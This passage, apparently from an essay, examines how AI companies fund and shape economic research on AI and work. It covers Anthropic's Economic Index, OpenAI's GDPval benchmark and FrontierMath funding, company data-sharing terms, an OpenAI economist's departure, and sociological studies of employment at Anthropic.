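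OpenAI also funds policy work. In August 2026 it announced grants to another 14 projects (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The recipients include the American Enterprise Institute, the Tax Foundation and the Progressive Policy Institute, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *PPI in Semafor* (2026).

Microsoft, which also supports the NBER, runs an AI Economy Institute for outside researchers. *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms*, from Microsoft, describes the institute's third research call, on how the companies furthest ahead with AI are changing work. Google's charitable arm helps fund J-PAL's randomized trials.

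### What the Economic Index measures

Anthropic has published its Economic Index since February 2025. The company's AI model, Claude, reads a sample of anonymized conversations and answers set questions about each one, such as how complex the task was, how much freedom Claude had and whether it succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic then matches each task to an occupation that typically involves it, so a request for help with a faulty program counts toward programming, whatever the user's job is.

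The June 2026 edition shows that people's involvement depends heavily on the product they use. Anthropic (2026) found that people typically go through 13 rounds of discussion to get a blog post from Claude's chat or office products, while the typical person using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, gives a single instruction. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computation as those from the worst-paid third, and people took 1.53 times as many turns in them. Anthropic thinks this looks more like AI assisting workers than replacing them. But the comparison leaves out Claude Code, where people delegate more, so it may understate replacement.

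Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their jobs. People who delegated the most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, though Anthropic could not rule out that AI enthusiasts delegate more.

The respondents were also not typical workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The analysis left out infrequent users, so someone who lost a job to AI and then stopped using Claude would not appear in it. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things. Because of this gap, the Index shouldn't be read as a count of which workers use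 AI.

The Index still improves on the ratings Acemoglu used, which were of a 2023 model, because it records what people ask a current model to do. But it doesn't show whether employers saved money or what happened to their workers.

### GDPval, FrontierMath and Mechanize

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a test of whether AI can do paid professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, covering 44 occupations in nine large industries. Other professionals then compared AI and human work on a subset of the tasks without knowing which was which. The best model, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, matched or beat the human work in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting that its own GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

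A labor economist can learn more from GDPval than from a mathematics test, but GDPval covers single tasks with clear instructions. A lawyer also has to find out what a client wants and keep the client's trust. Demirer and colleagues' study of programmers showed how much of a gain on individual tasks can disappear before anyone ships a product.

OpenAI paid for part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test. It commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said its contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that Epoch should have pressed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. When Epoch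 ran its own test in April 2025, the released version of o3 scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version and probably used more computing power, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but readers had good reason to want an independent test.

Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025 to start Mechanize with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Besiroglu and Erdil had written the 2023 review of the arguments about explosive growth. Mechanize aims to automate all work and builds simulated workplaces where AI companies can train their models. Some people in AI safety complained that donors who feared rapid progress had helped build the careers of people who now wanted to speed it up.

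The founders' later business interests suggest a risk for donors who pay people to study how AI could transform the economy: some of those researchers may decide that the transformation should come sooner. Those interests don't affect the algebra in the founders' review. Donors could face the same risk if they fund an ethnographer who spends two years in an AI company and then accepts a job there.

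### What companies control when they share data

Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on how people use AI, and that these companies often analyze it to answer their own questions. In spring 2026 it let three outside groups design their own studies: a Stanford lab that works on language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people think, and METR. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and Anthropic shared categories and totals but never the conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations people gave AI consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

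| Condition | Anthropic's pilot | OpenAI's Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of researchers | Anthropic chose three groups it already knew | OpenAI chose from an open call |
| Choice of question | Researchers, within what the tool could answer | Researchers, but OpenAI favored its own priority questions |
| Data | Categories and totals | Approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement, but no conversations |
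| Grounds for review | Privacy, misuse, confidential information, accuracy | Privacy, legal compliance, accuracy, "appropriate context" |

Anthropic's agreements explicitly allowed the researchers to publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company edited or removed categories covering between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study, mainly because they described how users had evaded its safeguards. Anthropic also dropped the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories. It may well have been right, but outsiders can't check because they can't read the conversations.

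The pilot also excluded Anthropic's business customers, so labor economists could learn very little from it about how a bank, for example, had reorganized its back office around Claude.

OpenAI promises researchers independence in study design and analysis but requires them to share intermediate findings and coordinate publication with the company. The phrase "appropriate context" could mean a note about methods, or it could mean pressure to soften a result. Anthropic's right to protect confidential information could be just as restrictive in practice, judging by its redactions to METR's assessment of its research.

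AI companies would have less control over research if users gave data directly to researchers. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, recommended that the companies build tools for users to donate their records. Volunteers might differ from other users, but the companies would no longer decide which questions researchers could ask.

### Cunningham's departure from OpenAI

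The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, frustrated with limits on what its economic research team could publish, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. People who spoke to WIRED said that in a farewell message he described a tension between serious research and working as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left. OpenAI denied suppressing research.

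Gizmodo repeats WIRED's report that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, who ran OpenAI's global affairs department and was known as a political strategist. That arrangement gave outsiders a good reason to ask who approved publication, though it doesn't prove that anyone blocked a finding. OpenAI has since told applicants to the Exchange that it won't make public claims without credible measurement.

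OpenAI's economists have also published research on job losses. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, they warned against both overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run effects. Morningstar reports that they found 18% of American jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term, and thought even these jobs were more likely to change or grow in number than to disappear. That estimate may be honest, but it is also convenient for a company whose customers and regulators worry about unemployment.

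Selective publication can mislead readers even if every paper is sound. Suppose a company's economists complete 20 sound studies, and ten have results the company likes. If the company holds back five of the others, 67% of the published studies have results it likes, compared with 50% of all the studies. Outsiders could not detect this by checking the published papers.

A company's bias is hard to predict because evidence that AI can replace workers may help it win customers and investors, while reassuring evidence may help it with legislators. AI risk donors had a financial interest too, since Tallinn and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. But a donor who disliked a finding usually couldn't deny the researcher the data needed for the next study.

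Cunningham now works at METR, where his subjects include models of AI that improves itself, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

### A sociologist's studies of work with AI

Some of the companies' research uses methods that are nearly absent from the donors' grant records. Nathan Wilmers, first author on two Anthropic studies from autumn 2026, has a doctorate in sociology from Harvard, according to Equitable Growth's *Nathan Wilmers*. MIT Stone Center's *Meet the Team* lists him as a professor at MIT's business school who works on inequality and the sociology of labor.

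Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic itself in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even nontechnical employees would have needed half the week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. This is the kind of bottleneck Ben Jones described, at a company that uses AI as heavily as any.

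Junior employees fell from 21% of technical staff in early 2025 to 14%, and from 27% of technical hires to 9%. At a fast-growing company, the number of junior jobs can rise even as their share falls. If the technical staff had doubled from 100 to 200, for example, the number of juniors would have risen from 21 to 28. Wilmers and colleagues also reported on working conditions that employment records can't show. One employee spoke of "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything, and they found that the company's culture discouraged private work that AI agents couldn't see.

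For the second study, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Wilmers and two colleagues conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. They found few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing jobs around it. The sample included only Anthropic's customers, and people who still work at a company may know little about those who have left. By contrast, in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which an AI system interviewed users in 159 countries, an American technical support specialist described losing a job because the employer wanted to use AI instead.

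Microsoft has employed social scientists for much longer. Its research division hired the anthropologist Mary Gray in 2012. With the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, Gray wrote *Ghost Work* (2019), about the people in the United States and India who label data and check content for AI systems and online platforms. Technology companies have therefore paid for fieldwork before, including on the hidden labor behind their own products.

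Wilmers's study of Anthropic is closer to fieldwork inside an AI company than anything the donors are known to have funded. But its main findings are about output, hiring and how people manage AI agents. They don't explain how staff decide whether a model is safe enough to release, which a donor worried about catastrophe would most want to know.

### More labor evidence, mostly from economists

Company money has widened the range of research subjects. Anthropic's fund alone is more than twice the $89 million that Coefficient Giving had given to five organizations for forecasting and compute trends. All of the fund's priorities concern how people earn a living or share in economic gains. OpenAI asks about hiring, household welfare and unequal access to AI. It also invites research on market concentration and on businesses' dependence on AI platforms, which could produce uncomfortable findings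 about OpenAI.

The methods have changed less. OpenAI strongly encourages study designs that can separate cause from correlation, and Anthropic mostly wants trials, pilots and evaluations. These methods suit companies that have millions of usage records and can vary how they introduce a product. They are also suited to testing whether a policy works, which a few interviews can't do. Still, an anthropologist applying to either program would probably have to present fieldwork as part of an economist's project.

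AI companies also turned mainly to economists and quantitative researchers. Like Schmidt Sciences' grants, this makes it less likely that effective altruism alone explains the donors' preference for economists. Anthropic is weak evidence because several of its founders had ties to the movement, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have different histories and made similar choices. The companies' interest in labor economics also shows that donors could have funded much more of it without giving up quantitative methods.

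The bigger omission is research on the companies' own choices. Anthropic's five priorities are about how workers, employers and governments can adapt to AI, not how quickly companies should build or release it. The workplace experiments could help show whether AI serves people better by assisting them than by replacing them, but mostly in businesses that buy AI. Anthropic welcomes ambitious proposals outside its priorities, so a researcher could ask it to fund a study of release decisions. But few people would expect an oil company to be the main funder of research into its own safety failures, and the same caution applies to every AI company.

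Donors may achieve more by funding studies that companies have little reason to fund. Anthropic's agreements with its three outside groups would be a useful starting point for fieldwork inside a company, provided the researcher and the company agreed in advance on what was confidential.
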